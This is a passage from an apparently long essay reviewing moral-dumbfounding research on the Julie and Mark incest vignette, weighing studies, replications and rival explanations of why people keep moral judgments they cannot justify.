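Comparing the rate with zero is strange, because a single genuine case already shows that the true rate is above zero. It is more useful to ask how far above, and one case in 53 is compatible with a rate of up to about 9%. McHugh and colleagues add that the four cases found before the interviews were significantly more than zero, and that the interviews themselves applied pressure. An interviewer showed the students their contradictory answers and invited them to revise them. Royzman and colleagues had blamed social pressure for making people look dumbfounded, yet their own interviews used social pressure to reduce the number who did. Butterfill's objection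 about comparing stories also applies, since this study used only the siblings story.

### Seeing harm because the act seems wrong

So far the argument has assumed that people come to the story with a belief in harm and infer from it that the siblings did wrong. They could also judge the siblings wrong first and come to believe in the harm as a result.

In *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition* (2014), the psychologists Gray, Schein and Ward studied reactions to acts that apparently have no victim, such as covering a Bible with feces or watching animals mate to become aroused. According to McHugh and colleagues, the experiments found that people still implicitly saw harm in these acts. Schein and Gray (2017) developed this into a general theory that moral judgment involves perceiving someone as damaging a vulnerable victim, and that people perceive harm in every act they intuitively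 judge wrong.

The theory depends on a broad definition of harm. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) discusses Brahmin Indians who condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. They believed that this blocked the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, though an outsider might see only a broken food taboo that hurt nobody. The example is convincing because the belief is definite and the victim is a particular person. However, in a post published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, critics accuse Gray and his collaborators of a "bait-and-switch" that relies on a weak version of the hypothesis, in which harm can be personal, institutional or even spiritual. If damage to anything a person values counts as harm, it becomes very hard to describe a harmless wrong, and the claim that people always see harm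 no longer explains much about dumbfounding.

Royzman and colleagues draw on Gray, Schein and Ward's result, but they concede that it may show people inferring harm from wrongness, quickly and automatically, as someone who wakes up exhausted infers that she overworked the day before. If so, many of the 21 students in the interviews may have expected the siblings to suffer *because* they had already condemned them. Royzman and colleagues answer that the order doesn't matter. They argue that the students had a reason, because they sincerely believed in the harm, and that it was wrong to record them as having none.

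That answer is good enough for counting dumbfounded people, because the definition only requires that a person lack a supporting reason. It is less satisfactory for explaining what a judgment depends on. A father might dislike his daughter's boyfriend on sight and therefore suspect him of being after her money. He has a reason, and he believes it. But if the boyfriend turns out to be rich, the father will probably come to suspect him of something else. People like him would almost never count as dumbfounded, since they always have a reason to give, even though their judgments don't depend on any of those reasons.

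### The risk of harm

Someone who accepts that Julie and Mark came to no harm can still object that they took a terrible chance. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) tested whether this reason influences people. They used the cannibalism story and a milder version of the Julie and Mark story, in which the two are first cousins.

In their first experiment, 238 Americans recruited online rated how likely it was that each act could have had harmful consequences, and how wrong it was. People who saw more risk tended to judge the act more severely. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two further experiments, with 205 and 200 people, added ratings of disgust and four new stories, including one about a hiker and a dead coyote. The correlation between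 risk and wrongness was between 0.54 and 0.63 throughout both.

Stanley and colleagues argue that risk may therefore explain the link that earlier researchers found between disgust and condemnation. But their own data suggest that disgust may also matter, because it correlated with wrongness more strongly than risk did in five of the six stories. For the story about the cousins, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Correlations also can't show which came first, and people like the father in the example above would produce a strong one.

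The fourth experiment was designed to deal with that. Half of the 636 participants read about three ways the act could have done harm. For the cousins, the contraception could have failed, the sex could have damaged their relationship, or their families could have found out. The other half read about three irrelevant ways things could have been different, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Everyone then rated how wrong the act was, from 1 to 7.

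| Story | After reading about possible harms | After reading about irrelevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cousins | 5.04 | 4.57 |
| Cannibalism | 6.46 | 6.11 |

Thinking about risk made people judge more harshly, so their judgments respond to at least one reason. But the effect was less than half a point for both stories. People who had read only about irrelevant changes already clearly disapproved of the cannibalism and somewhat disapproved of the cousins. Some of them had probably thought of the risks themselves, but we can't tell from the experiment how many.

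Stanley and colleagues also never challenged participants or asked them to justify their judgments, so the experiments don't show that people who seem dumbfounded were relying on risk. They do identify a reason that is consistent with every detail of the story and that a reminder about the happy ending doesn't rebut. They also note that a person who appeals to risk still has to say why this particular risk was too great. Driving sober to the shops puts other people at risk too, and nobody condemns it.

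### Whether an endorsed reason is the real one

McHugh and colleagues accept that participants will agree to a reason if someone offers it, but reply that this doesn't show that the reason produced the judgment. In their example, John suggests an afternoon swim to his friend Pat, who doesn't want to go because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition is on, so the place will be packed, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat means it, and the crowd is a real reason to stay away, but he had turned down the swim before he heard about it.

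The crowd would count as Pat's reason under the exclusion criteria that Royzman and colleagues used. Participants only had to agree with a statement about norms or fail to believe a statement about harm to count as having a reason. McHugh and colleagues wanted to also require that people mention the reason themselves before anyone suggests it.

Their first study had 110 participants, about half recruited online and half through two Irish colleges. They chose between the two views about norms, read the story, rated the siblings' behaviour and explained their rating in their own words. They then went through the counterarguments and the three-answer question from the 2017 experiments, and finally took the belief check.

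Of the 110 people, 20 (18%) chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". McHugh and colleagues then applied the original exclusion criteria, removing everyone who endorsed the norm view or doubted that the story was harmless. None of the remaining 14 people had given the dumbfounded answer, so on this count dumbfounding disappears, as Royzman and colleagues said it would.

Next, they removed only those who had both endorsed a reason and written it down earlier. Coders gave participants the benefit of the doubt by accepting "it's just wrong" as a statement of the norm view. That left 52 people, eight of whom (15%) were dumbfounded.

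These results don't contradict each other, because 14 people are too few to show that dumbfounding never occurs. If its true rate among such people is *p*, the chance that none of 14 shows it is (1 − *p*)¹⁴, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 0.19. So finding none in 14 is compatible with any rate up to about 19%, including the 15% from the second count and the 18% from the whole sample.

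The team ran two more studies, with 111 and 502 people, and added a test of consistency. If people condemn the siblings because they object to harmful activities, they ought to object to other harmful activities. The team therefore asked participants about two people doing something that could harm either of them, about boxing, and about contact sports such as rugby. In the smaller study, only one person objected to all three. McHugh and colleagues concluded that hardly anyone has a general principle against harm, and from then on they ignored a participant's appeal to harm unless she also applied it to these cases.

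The table gives the number who chose the dumbfounded answer under each rule.

| Who remains in the count | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| People who endorsed no reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| People who didn't both endorse and state a reason | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
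| As above, but harm counts only if applied to sport too | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The consistency test is too demanding. A person can approve of boxing because boxers train for it, agree to the rules and get something out of it, and still think that sex will ruin the relationship between a brother and sister. Someone who objects to drunk driving doesn't have to object to rugby. McHugh and colleagues themselves allow that people might have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm, which is what Royzman and colleagues had in mind. The bottom row of the table should therefore be treated as weak evidence.

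The requirement to state a reason is more sensible, but the main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. McHugh and colleagues point out that, in the first study, 12 of the 22 people who chose "There is nothing wrong" had endorsed a reason to condemn the siblings. Such a reason can't explain their verdict, so McHugh and colleagues are right that endorsing a reason is a poor guide to what moves people. This fits the five approving students in the earlier interviews who also expected bad consequences. McHugh and colleagues also say their own rule is more accurate because it wrongly excludes only one of the 22. But participants wrote down reasons for their own verdict, and someone who thinks the siblings did nothing wrong naturally won't write that they caused harm. The rule was therefore bound to do well on this test, however badly it does with people who condemn.

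Counting only stated reasons could well classify some people who condemn an act as dumbfounded when they do have reasons. A participant who types a few words for a small payment may leave out something she believes, as Cassie did with her doubts about Bernie's research. Stanley and colleagues note that people seldom have to explain what is wrong with incest, and may struggle to put a reason about risk into words. But a count that accepts mere endorsement of a reason misses some people whose reasons were afterthoughts. The true number of dumbfounded people probably lies between the two counts.

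There is also more agreement here than the argument suggests. The second row uses Royzman and colleagues' exclusion criteria, and with larger samples the result is no longer zero. In the third study, nine people thought that norm-breaking is wrong only when it hurts someone, believed that the siblings' story involved no harm, still said that what the siblings did was wrong, and admitted that they couldn't think of a reason. Careless clicking is unlikely to account for all nine. Someone clicking at random would pass the norm question half the time and both belief questions a quarter of the time, then pick the dumbfounded answer a third of the time, so one random clicker in 24 would end up in this group. If a tenth of the 502 participants clicked at random, they would supply about two of the nine.

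On the strictest criteria, the two sides measured almost the same rate, nine out of 502 people (1.8%) compared with Royzman and colleagues' one in 53 (1.9%). They disagree about how many of the people those criteria exclude were really relying on the reasons they endorsed. Jacobson's explanation doesn't fully cover the remainder, since these people answered an online survey with no interviewer to give in to, although a page of counterarguments may have put milder pressure on them.

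### What people without reasons did

A rate of 2% means that dumbfounding in the strict sense is rare, but it doesn't show what people do when they lack a reason. Answering that requires looking at everyone who passed the exclusion criteria, whatever their verdict.

Most of the people without a reason did not condemn the siblings. Ten of the 14 in the Royzman study had said that the sex was OK. In the three studies by McHugh and colleagues, 10 out of 14, 16 out of 20 and 59 out of 84 of those who endorsed no reason chose "There is nothing wrong". These proportions are between 70% and 80% in all four samples, compared with about 25% of all the participants in the three McHugh studies.

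The ten students in the Royzman study had approved of the siblings four weeks before anyone asked them about harm or norms, and nothing suggests that they had ever thought otherwise. In the first McHugh study, only two of the 110 moved away from "wrong" during the session, and both stopped at neutral. So these people mostly had no judgment to give up, and the results don't show that people abandon judgments they can't support. They show that condemnation and reasons tend to go together, which would happen if reasons produce judgments, but also if people who condemn an act then find reasons against it.

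Only the four students who had answered "not OK" without an apparent reason could show what happens when such a judgment is scrutinized. Royzman and colleagues interviewed each of them between the second and third surveys. They showed the students their earlier answers, invited them to revise any that seemed wrong, and pointed out the conflict to any student who changed nothing.

One woman gave up her judgment of the siblings. Another kept hers but gave up the principle, deciding that breaking a norm can be wrong even when it hurts no one. One man said he had only meant to report what society thinks and didn't condemn the siblings himself. Stanley and colleagues later raised the possibility that participants in general sometimes say "not OK" to describe a norm they don't share. The other man agreed that he condemned the siblings and that this contradicted his principles, but he didn't change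 his judgment or his principles.

Excluding the man who never disapproved leaves three people. One dropped the judgment, one kept it by finding a reason, and one kept it without a reason. With so few people, the share who would drop it in general could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so it would be a mistake to cite this study as showing either that people drop a judgment once they see that it lacks support or that they don't.

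Even a few cases can show that something is possible. The woman who revised her principle and the woman who revised her verdict both ended up consistent, so someone who finds a conflict between a judgment and a principle can resolve it by changing either one. A person may trust the judgment more and treat it as evidence that the principle was too narrow. The last man is closer to what the dissolution claim rules out, since he saw the problem and still kept the judgment. But Royzman and colleagues describe him as unable or unwilling to resolve the conflict. If he was unable, he may have been stuck with a feeling he would rather not have, whereas if he was unwilling, he may have decided that he didn't need a reason.

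## Why a judgment might outlast its reasons

Even by the strictest count, a few people still condemn Julie and Mark without any reason that researchers can find, and many more keep the judgment after giving up the argument. Perceived harm may explain why so many people who condemn the pair turn out to have a reason, but it can't explain why the rest keep their judgment. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several explanations, which differ over what a dumbfounded person would find if she kept looking for a reason.

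### Arguing for the benefit of others

In Haidt's social intuitionist model, running out of arguments does not weaken a judgment, because the intuition that produced it remains. Other people can still change the judgment. Haidt thinks their arguments work by triggering new intuitions in the listener, and that logic alone seldom persuades anyone. Judgments can also spread without arguments, because people tend to adopt those of their friends.

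In Haidt's example, a friend tells you that someone called Robert has mistreated her. You will probably side with her without wondering whether Robert had good reasons. If Robert is your friend too, the two of you may argue, each trying to change how the other sees his behaviour. Haidt expects your views to move closer together if at least one of you began without a strong feeling. If you both began with strong and opposite feelings, as people often do about abortion, he expects the argument to achieve little or even push you further apart.

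Haidt cites the 1993 study of harmless offences, in which participants' feelings, measured by whether it would bother them to watch the act, predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. He and a colleague found the same in 2001 when they interviewed liberals and conservatives about sexual morality. But Royzman and colleagues found that beliefs about harm were the better predictor in the case of the siblings. These findings are also only correlations, and someone might be bothered by watching an act because she already thinks it is wrong. Haidt himself raises this kind of objection to a rival study, which found that people who think life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion. He points out that they may have adopted the belief because they already opposed abortion.

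Haidt also relies on research showing that people use reasoning to defend conclusions they like. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of this literature, notes that most of it concerns judgments about oneself. For example, people look for and remember information that makes them seem clever or healthy. Judging the siblings doesn't obviously affect a person's self-image, so this research may not apply to that case. But the review also finds some evidence of the same bias in moral judgments when people have no personal stake.

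If Haidt is right, a person who reflects alone will mostly produce more defences of her judgment, and will find no others once these have failed. Another person is more likely than she is to change her mind, perhaps by getting her to imagine the siblings as her friends. Haidt also warns that making people search for reasons can alter their attitudes temporarily, so a person who changes her verdict in an interview may not have changed it permanently.

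### Principles that people use but can't state

People may also follow a principle they cannot put into words. To test this, a researcher has to establish that a principle guides someone's judgments before asking them to state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) did this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, using pairs of stories that differed in only one respect.

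In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people further along the track. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him. Both men kill one person to save five. Evan uses the death as a means, because his plan works only if the man is in the way. For Dennis the death is a side effect, because he would have saved the five even if nobody had been on the bridge.

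Other pairs compared doing harm with allowing it to happen, or pushing the victim by hand with using a lever. On a website, 332 people rated the stories in all 18 pairs. In 17 pairs, they judged one story significantly more harshly, as the relevant principle predicted. The researchers then showed participants pairs they had rated in line with one of the principles, and asked them to explain the difference in their ratings. They analysed 526 explanations, some of which fit more than one row of this table.

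| Explanation | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Could not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to explain them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a slip, or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

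Most people could explain why they had judged a harmful action more harshly than a harmful omission, but fewer than a third could explain why they had judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect.

In five of the six pairs, the distinction between means and side effects shifted the average rating by at most half a point on a seven-point scale, so some people may have followed the principle by chance and had nothing to report. When Cushman and colleagues accounted for the size of the shift, the differences in how well people explained themselves remained.

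A later experiment, *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024), also found a much larger effect. Participants read stories in which a bystander can save five workers from a trolley only by gesturing. In some versions, the gesture brings a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. In others, it gets the workers to safety but also leads another man to step in front of the trolley. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), participants rated gesturing about 3.2 on average when the man's death was the means of saving the workers and about 5.0 when it was a side effect.

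The last row of Cushman and colleagues' table bears on the dispute about whether people believe the story of Julie and Mark. Some participants who couldn't explain their ratings assumed that a harm would not happen, although the story plainly said it would. Participants gave such explanations, or claimed to have pressed the wrong button, nearly twice as often after judging a means or contact pair as after judging an action pair, even though some of the same stories appeared in both kinds of pair. The researchers conclude that people made up some of these explanations because they couldn't find a better one. Some of the disbelief about the siblings' happy ending may also arise when participants have to justify themselves. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) had reported something similar. Participants hypnotized to feel disgust judged more severely, and some invented explanations when they couldn't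 justify their verdicts. That experiment supports Haidt's model better than the correlations do, because the researchers changed the feeling and the verdicts changed with it.

The philosopher Susan Dwyer argued in 2009 that moral dumbfounding supports comparing morality to grammar. Moral judgment might depend on principles that ordinary people can't articulate, just as speakers order adjectives by a rule they can't state. In *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?*, Butterfill objects that her conclusion is too general. Because some stories dumbfound people more than others, the evidence shows only that some moral judgments don't come from reasoning with principles the person knows. Cushman and colleagues' figures support him. People could state the principle about action and omission, so the researchers propose that several systems produce moral judgments and that only some of these systems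 work outside awareness.

The comparison with grammar also confuses being unable to state the principle that one's verdicts follow with being unable to give a reason to accept that principle. Someone may know that she judges harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions and still be unable to say why the actions are worse. In the siblings' case, she can easily state a principle that is enough to predict her verdict, "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex", but the interviewer wants to know what supports it.

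If hidden principles explain dumbfounding, then people can uncover them through reflection, especially by comparing cases that differ in one respect, but they may not like what they find. Several participants worked out that physical contact had influenced them and then disowned the principle, including one who wrote that the view "is hard to justify now". A native speaker who learns the rule for ordering adjectives doesn't usually decide that "a red big car" was fine all along. Moral principles seem easier to reject than grammatical rules once people can see them, although the experiment didn't ask participants to rate the stories again, so we don't know how many would have changed their verdicts.

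### Learning that something is wrong without learning why

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, argue that people learn to classify acts as right or wrong much as they learn to classify anything else. A frequent traveler quickly recognizes what belongs in a suitcase because she has sorted things into "pack" and "leave behind" many times. Likewise, a child sees how people react to an act, learns to treat it as wrong, and gets faster and more consistent each time she does so. Eventually the classification is automatic, and there may be no hidden principle behind it to uncover.

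General rules can develop from these classifications. Someone who has learned separately that hitting and kicking are wrong may group them as hurting people, and later extend the group to hurting animals. She will then appear to have been following a rule against harm, although she learned the individual classifications first.

Taboos are unusual because people agree about them and don't discuss them. McHugh and colleagues give the example of a Scottish parliamentary committee that dismissed a petition to legalize incest without discussion. Most people who hear about incest call it wrong, perhaps look disgusted, and change the subject. They get repeated practice at condemning it but hardly any at explaining why, so when an interviewer asks for a reason, they may have none to recall.

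The same difficulty occurs outside morality. In one set of studies, people confidently decided whether an imaginary creature was a cat but struggled to explain why. People also tend to think they understand how something works until they try to explain it and are surprised that they can't. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. McHugh and colleagues suspect that this illusion and dumbfounding have a common cause, though they call the parallels between moral judgment and categorization only suggestive.

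The account fits incest and cannibalism better than it fits the trolley story. People often argue about killing, and philosophy teachers often discuss trolley cases, yet in India and the Middle East the trolley story dumbfounded more people than any other. A direct test could compare people who have debated the incest taboo at length with similar people who haven't. If people lack reasons because they rarely discuss the taboo, the debaters should be dumbfounded less often.

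If this explanation is right, a person who reflects on a taboo will either find no reason for her judgment or construct a rule that happens to fit her verdicts. Changing her mind may take practice more than argument, so a judgment that survives an hour of cross-examination might still weaken through many small exceptions. McHugh and colleagues predict that someone who repeatedly excuses a close friend for fiddling expenses will gradually become more lenient about fiddling expenses in general, even if she never decides to.

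### When habit and deliberation disagree

A related explanation treats dumbfounding as an unresolved conflict between habit and deliberation. A person habitually judges that the siblings did wrong, but when she deliberates, she can't find a reason. She remains dumbfounded unless she thinks harder and finds one, or overrides the habit and changes her verdict.

In *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding* (2018), McHugh, McGann and colleagues tested this by making deliberation harder. They gave people the story of Julie and Mark along with a memory task, such as remembering a string of eight letters and digits or a pattern of dots. If finding a reason takes deliberation, people with a memory task should find fewer reasons and more often admit to having none or decide that nothing was wrong.

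The results were inconsistent. Across four studies, with 66, 100, 129 and 127 people, the memory task significantly changed the answers in only the first and third. In the first, it mainly increased the number who chose "There is nothing wrong", from five out of 33 to 15 out of 33. In the third, it mainly increased the number who admitted having no reason, from 8% to 25%. In the fourth, a separate check found no sign that the memory task had distracted anyone. Adding together the counts from all four studies gives this picture:

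| Answer | No memory task, or an easier one (206 people) | Memory task (216 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason" | 62% | 50% |
| "There is nothing wrong" | 22% | 28% |
| "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" | 16% | 23% |

McHugh and colleagues report a larger drop in the share of people with reasons, from 65% to 48%, but in their comparison they count 44 people from the second study who neglected the memory task as part of the group that was not given one.

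These experiments come unusually close to testing what people do when they lack a reason. The researchers assigned people to the memory task at random, so any difference between the groups should come from the task, at least before exclusions for poor memory scores. The task left more people without a reason. In the combined counts, about half of these additional people said that nothing was wrong, and the other half kept condemning the siblings. That would suggest that people who fail to find a reason are about equally likely to do either. But both increases are small enough to be due to chance, and a larger study points the other way.

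*Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), by the same team, reports an experiment with 1,686 people. The researchers again predicted that a mental load would leave fewer people with reasons and more either dumbfounded or willing to change their judgment, and they registered this prediction in advance. Under load, fewer people gave reasons and more were dumbfounded, but the load did not lead people to change their judgments. This agrees with the distraction experiment that Björklund and colleagues left out of their 2000 manuscript.

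People mostly seem to keep their judgment when something stops them from finding reasons for it. But a memory task stops them for only a few minutes, and someone busy remembering dots may reasonably assume that she had a reason yesterday and will have one again tomorrow. It is harder to keep a judgment after searching long and carefully for reasons and finding none.

The result also fits Haidt's model, in which the verdict doesn't depend on the arguments and so shouldn't change when a distraction makes them harder to find. The conflict explanation didn't predict whether cognitive load would produce more dumbfounding or more changes of mind, so the result is weaker evidence for it. Its more distinctive prediction is that dumbfounding should become rarer when people have more time and fewer distractions, because they can then resolve the conflict. Experiments that encourage people to reflect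 test that prediction better.

### Reasons that other people keep

All these explanations place the cause of dumbfounding inside one person's head, but it may lie in how people share the work of reasoning. Most people know not to mix bleach with ammonia, though many couldn't explain the chemistry. It's reasonable for them to follow the rule because they learned it in a community that includes chemists they could ask. If moral reasons work in a similar way, a person might hold a judgment that she can't justify but that her priest, her grandmother or a family lawyer could.

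Someone interviewed about Julie and Mark has to defend her verdict on the spot, without help from others, against an interviewer who has prepared counterarguments. Her failure would show the limits of arguing alone, but it would be weak evidence that her judgment lacks support.

This explanation differs from the social part of Haidt's model, in which other people can influence a person's intuitions just by condemning something. Here, other people also hold reasons that she relies on without knowing what they are. This implies that she will find no reason when she reflects alone, but may find one after talking to the right people. Researchers could test this by letting dumbfounded participants consult someone they trust before answering again. They would need to distinguish reasons the community already had from ones the pair made up during the conversation.

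Relying on others for a reason works only if somebody has one. A chemist can explain the bleach, but if McHugh and colleagues are right about taboos, people who share a taboo may all have learned the verdict in the same way. Each of them could assume that someone else knows the reason. Jacobson and other philosophers have produced reasons to condemn incest, but that doesn't show that anyone else's judgment depends on those reasons.

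### Whether it is unreasonable to keep the judgment

Suppose a person has looked for a reason, found none and kept her judgment anyway. One view is that she ought to drop it. If she can't say what is wrong with an act, she seems to have no grounds for condemning the people who did it, especially if she would punish them. This rule would also get rid of many prejudices, which often feel as certain as sound judgments.

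Suppose a woman feels uneasy when a swimming coach offers her son free private lessons. She tells her husband that it would be wrong to accept. He points out that the coach has good references and that other parents like him, and she can't say what bothers her. Under the rule that people should give up judgments they can't justify, she should drop her objection. That could be a serious mistake if her unease comes from years of watching how adults behave around children, because she may have noticed something in the coach's manner that she can't describe.

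The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuitions of this kind in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014). Critics often describe moral intuition as a reflex, but he cites research suggesting that the brain systems behind such feelings are flexible and learn from experience. An intuition could then reflect information that a person can't put into words. In a well-known gambling experiment, for instance, people learn to tell good decks of cards from bad ones, even though they may not be able to explain the difference.

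Railton later argued that people's intuitions model the whole situation, including what kind of person would act in a certain way. He compared a bystander who waves five workers off the track, inadvertently leading another man onto it, with one who beckons a man onto the track to stop the trolley. When he asked people to imagine that the bystander was their roommate, 68% said their trust would stay the same if the roommate had waved, but 79% said it would fall if the roommate had beckoned. McHugh and colleagues later showed that people responded to whether the death was a means or a side effect, not to the gesture itself. This corrects Railton's example but doesn't undermine his larger point, because their participants also rated a friend as less trustworthy if the friend had used the death as a means. A principle that so few people can state may therefore help them judge whom to trust, although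 nobody has shown that it makes those judgments more accurate.

Railton's defence is less convincing when applied to Julie and Mark. Intuitions improve through feedback, and hardly anyone has seen how sex between siblings turns out. People do know a good deal about families, jealousy and secrets, so they may be right to expect such a night to end badly. But in the story it doesn't, and people whose intuitions were formed by ordinary cases may still react as though it did. Their reaction may be useful evidence about incest in general without revealing anything new about Julie and Mark.

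The source of the feedback also matters. The woman at the swimming pool learned from how people behaved. If taboos are learned in the way McHugh and colleagues describe, most people's feelings about incest come from other people's disgust and silence. Those feelings are good evidence of what the community condemns, but much weaker evidence that the community is right to condemn it. Someone who grew up among people equally disgusted by marriage between castes would have acquired her intuition in the same way, and it would probably feel just as trustworthy to her.

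*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* raises the related objection that even if learning systems produce our moral intuitions, philosophers still need to give reasons to trust those intuitions before using them in arguments. This demand is more plausible than the rule that a person must drop any judgment she can't support directly. The woman could meet it by pointing out that her hunches about people have usually been right. She would then have a reason to trust her judgment without yet having a reason to distrust the coach.

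But she can't go on giving reasons forever. If she says that the lessons might put her son at risk, someone could ask why his safety matters, and her answer would invite another question. *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?* discusses the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that "Basic values provide reasons, but they are not based on reasons." Butterfill thinks that Prinz misreads the dumbfounding experiments, but the problem of where reasons stop doesn't depend on any experiment. If a rule required people to drop every value they couldn't support with a further one, they would lose all their values, including the one that made them want to follow the rule.

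A person can reasonably keep a judgment, then, even if she can't defend it. Keeping it becomes unreasonable when she learns that it comes from something she rejects, as did the participants who realized that physical contact had swayed them. Someone who knows nothing about where her intuition came from needn't abandon it, but she has good reason to be less sure of it and to hesitate before punishing anyone because of it.

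How much further reflection would help her depends on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | What a person finds when she reflects | What could change her judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition first, arguments afterwards | Invents reasons, and finds none once these have failed | A new feeling about the case, usually prompted by someone else |
| Principles she can't state | Uncovers the principle by comparing cases, or invents another explanation | Seeing the principle and rejecting it |
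| Learned categories | Finds no reason for a taboo, or invents a rule that fits her verdicts | Repeatedly treating the act as acceptable |
| Conflict between habit and deliberation | Finds a reason if she has enough time and attention, and none if she is distracted | Deliberating long enough to override the habit |
| Reasons held by a community | Finds none alone, but may uncover one by asking others | Learning that nobody else has a reason either |
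| Information learned from experience | Finds none at first, but may later uncover what she had noticed | New experience, or evidence that the old experience was misleading |

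## What happens when people are given arguments and time to think

An interview about Julie and Mark is a poor test of how reflection affects a judgment, because participants have to answer quickly and under social pressure. Most of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed changed their minds a few minutes later and took back what they had said. A better test would give people a good argument and time alone to think about it before asking for their judgment.

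Psychologists have run several experiments that come closer to giving people arguments and time to think, but a judgment can survive reflection in more than one way. A person may hold the same verdict as firmly as before, hold it less firmly, or hold it for a new reason. Someone who has found a new reason is no longer dumbfounded, but an experimenter who records only verdicts will miss this change.

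### Two minutes with a good argument

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), the psychologists Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave 142 people from a Harvard volunteer pool the story of Julie and Mark, along with an argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some read the weak argument that making love adds to the amount of love in the world. Others read the stronger argument that humans evolved to find incest disgusting because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so the disgust is no guide to what Julie and Mark did, since they used contraception. Within each group, some gave their verdict immediately and others had to wait two minutes.

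The strong argument adds an explanation of the person's own reaction to the point that nobody got hurt. If that explanation is right, her reaction is out of place in this case. If she accepts it, she has learned something about where her judgment comes from that should make her trust it less.

People who had to wait before answering were more accepting of the siblings if they had read the strong argument rather than the weak one, while which argument people read made no difference among those who answered immediately. This finding would be important if it were reliable, because Haidt expects private reasoning to change a judgment only rarely, mainly when the feeling behind it is weak, and few feelings are stronger than the aversion to incest.

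A Czech team tried to repeat the experiment with students and published the results under the same title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022). They preregistered both attempts, committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the two-minute wait affected how acceptable people found the incest, separately or together. In the second, with 717 students, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger among students who had time to think. The team concluded that the effect of the wait either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people.

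Chance seems the more likely explanation for the original result. Paxton and colleagues divided 142 people among four combinations of argument and timing, or about 35 people in each, and a difference that appears only in some groups of that size can easily be chance. The Czech replications included 1,064 students in all, more than seven times as many people. Harvard volunteers may still respond to arguments differently from Czech students, and Paxton's doctoral thesis, *Reason, Reflection, and Moral Change* (2014), which reports six studies, ends with a list of conditions under which reflection had made a difference. But nobody has shown which condition the Czech replications lacked.

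These results do not show that condemnation of incest survives good arguments. Everyone in the experiments read an argument in the siblings' defence, and the researchers compared people who read a strong argument with people who read a weak one. The comparison can therefore detect only whether the strong argument softened verdicts more than the weak one did. If both arguments softened verdicts equally, it would show no difference.

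The strong argument also has a problem, because it addresses disgust and inbreeding but not the relationship between the siblings. Nearly all the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed about their reasons for condemning the siblings thought the sex would damage that relationship. A person who thinks so could accept everything the argument says about evolution and still have her original reason, so her verdict would survive as an ordinary conviction with a reason behind it.

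### Trick questions before hard choices

Paxton and colleagues also tried to make people more reflective in general, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Someone who has just caught herself making this kind of mistake may be more suspicious of her next gut reaction.

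Some participants did these problems before judging three dilemmas, and others after. In each dilemma, killing one person saves several. A submarine captain can shoot a dying crewman so that the oxygen lasts for everyone else, a mother can smother her crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with her, and a woman can push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Participants rated the killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). A higher rating is more utilitarian because it means giving the number of lives saved priority over the rule against killing.

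Those who did the problems first gave an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.25 for the others. The difference was moderate, at 0.43 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant. Among those who did the problems first, people who solved more of them also gave more utilitarian ratings, with a correlation of 0.39. The other group showed no such correlation, which suggests that solving the problems had put people in a reflective frame of mind.

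Two later replication attempts failed, one by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and one by Fereday in 2019, according to Pereira's (2024) report on a student project at Stanford, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*.

| Experiment | Average rating, problems first | Average rating, dilemmas first | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 3.77 | 3.25 | 92 |
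| Attie and Knobe | 3.19 | 2.99 | 298 |
| Fereday | 3.54 | 3.66 | 84 |

These failures aren't equally informative. An experiment needs about 86 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Fereday had about half that number, which gave her only a slightly better than even chance, so her null result is weak evidence. Attie and Knobe had about 150 in each group and would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size. They found a difference in the same direction, but it was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

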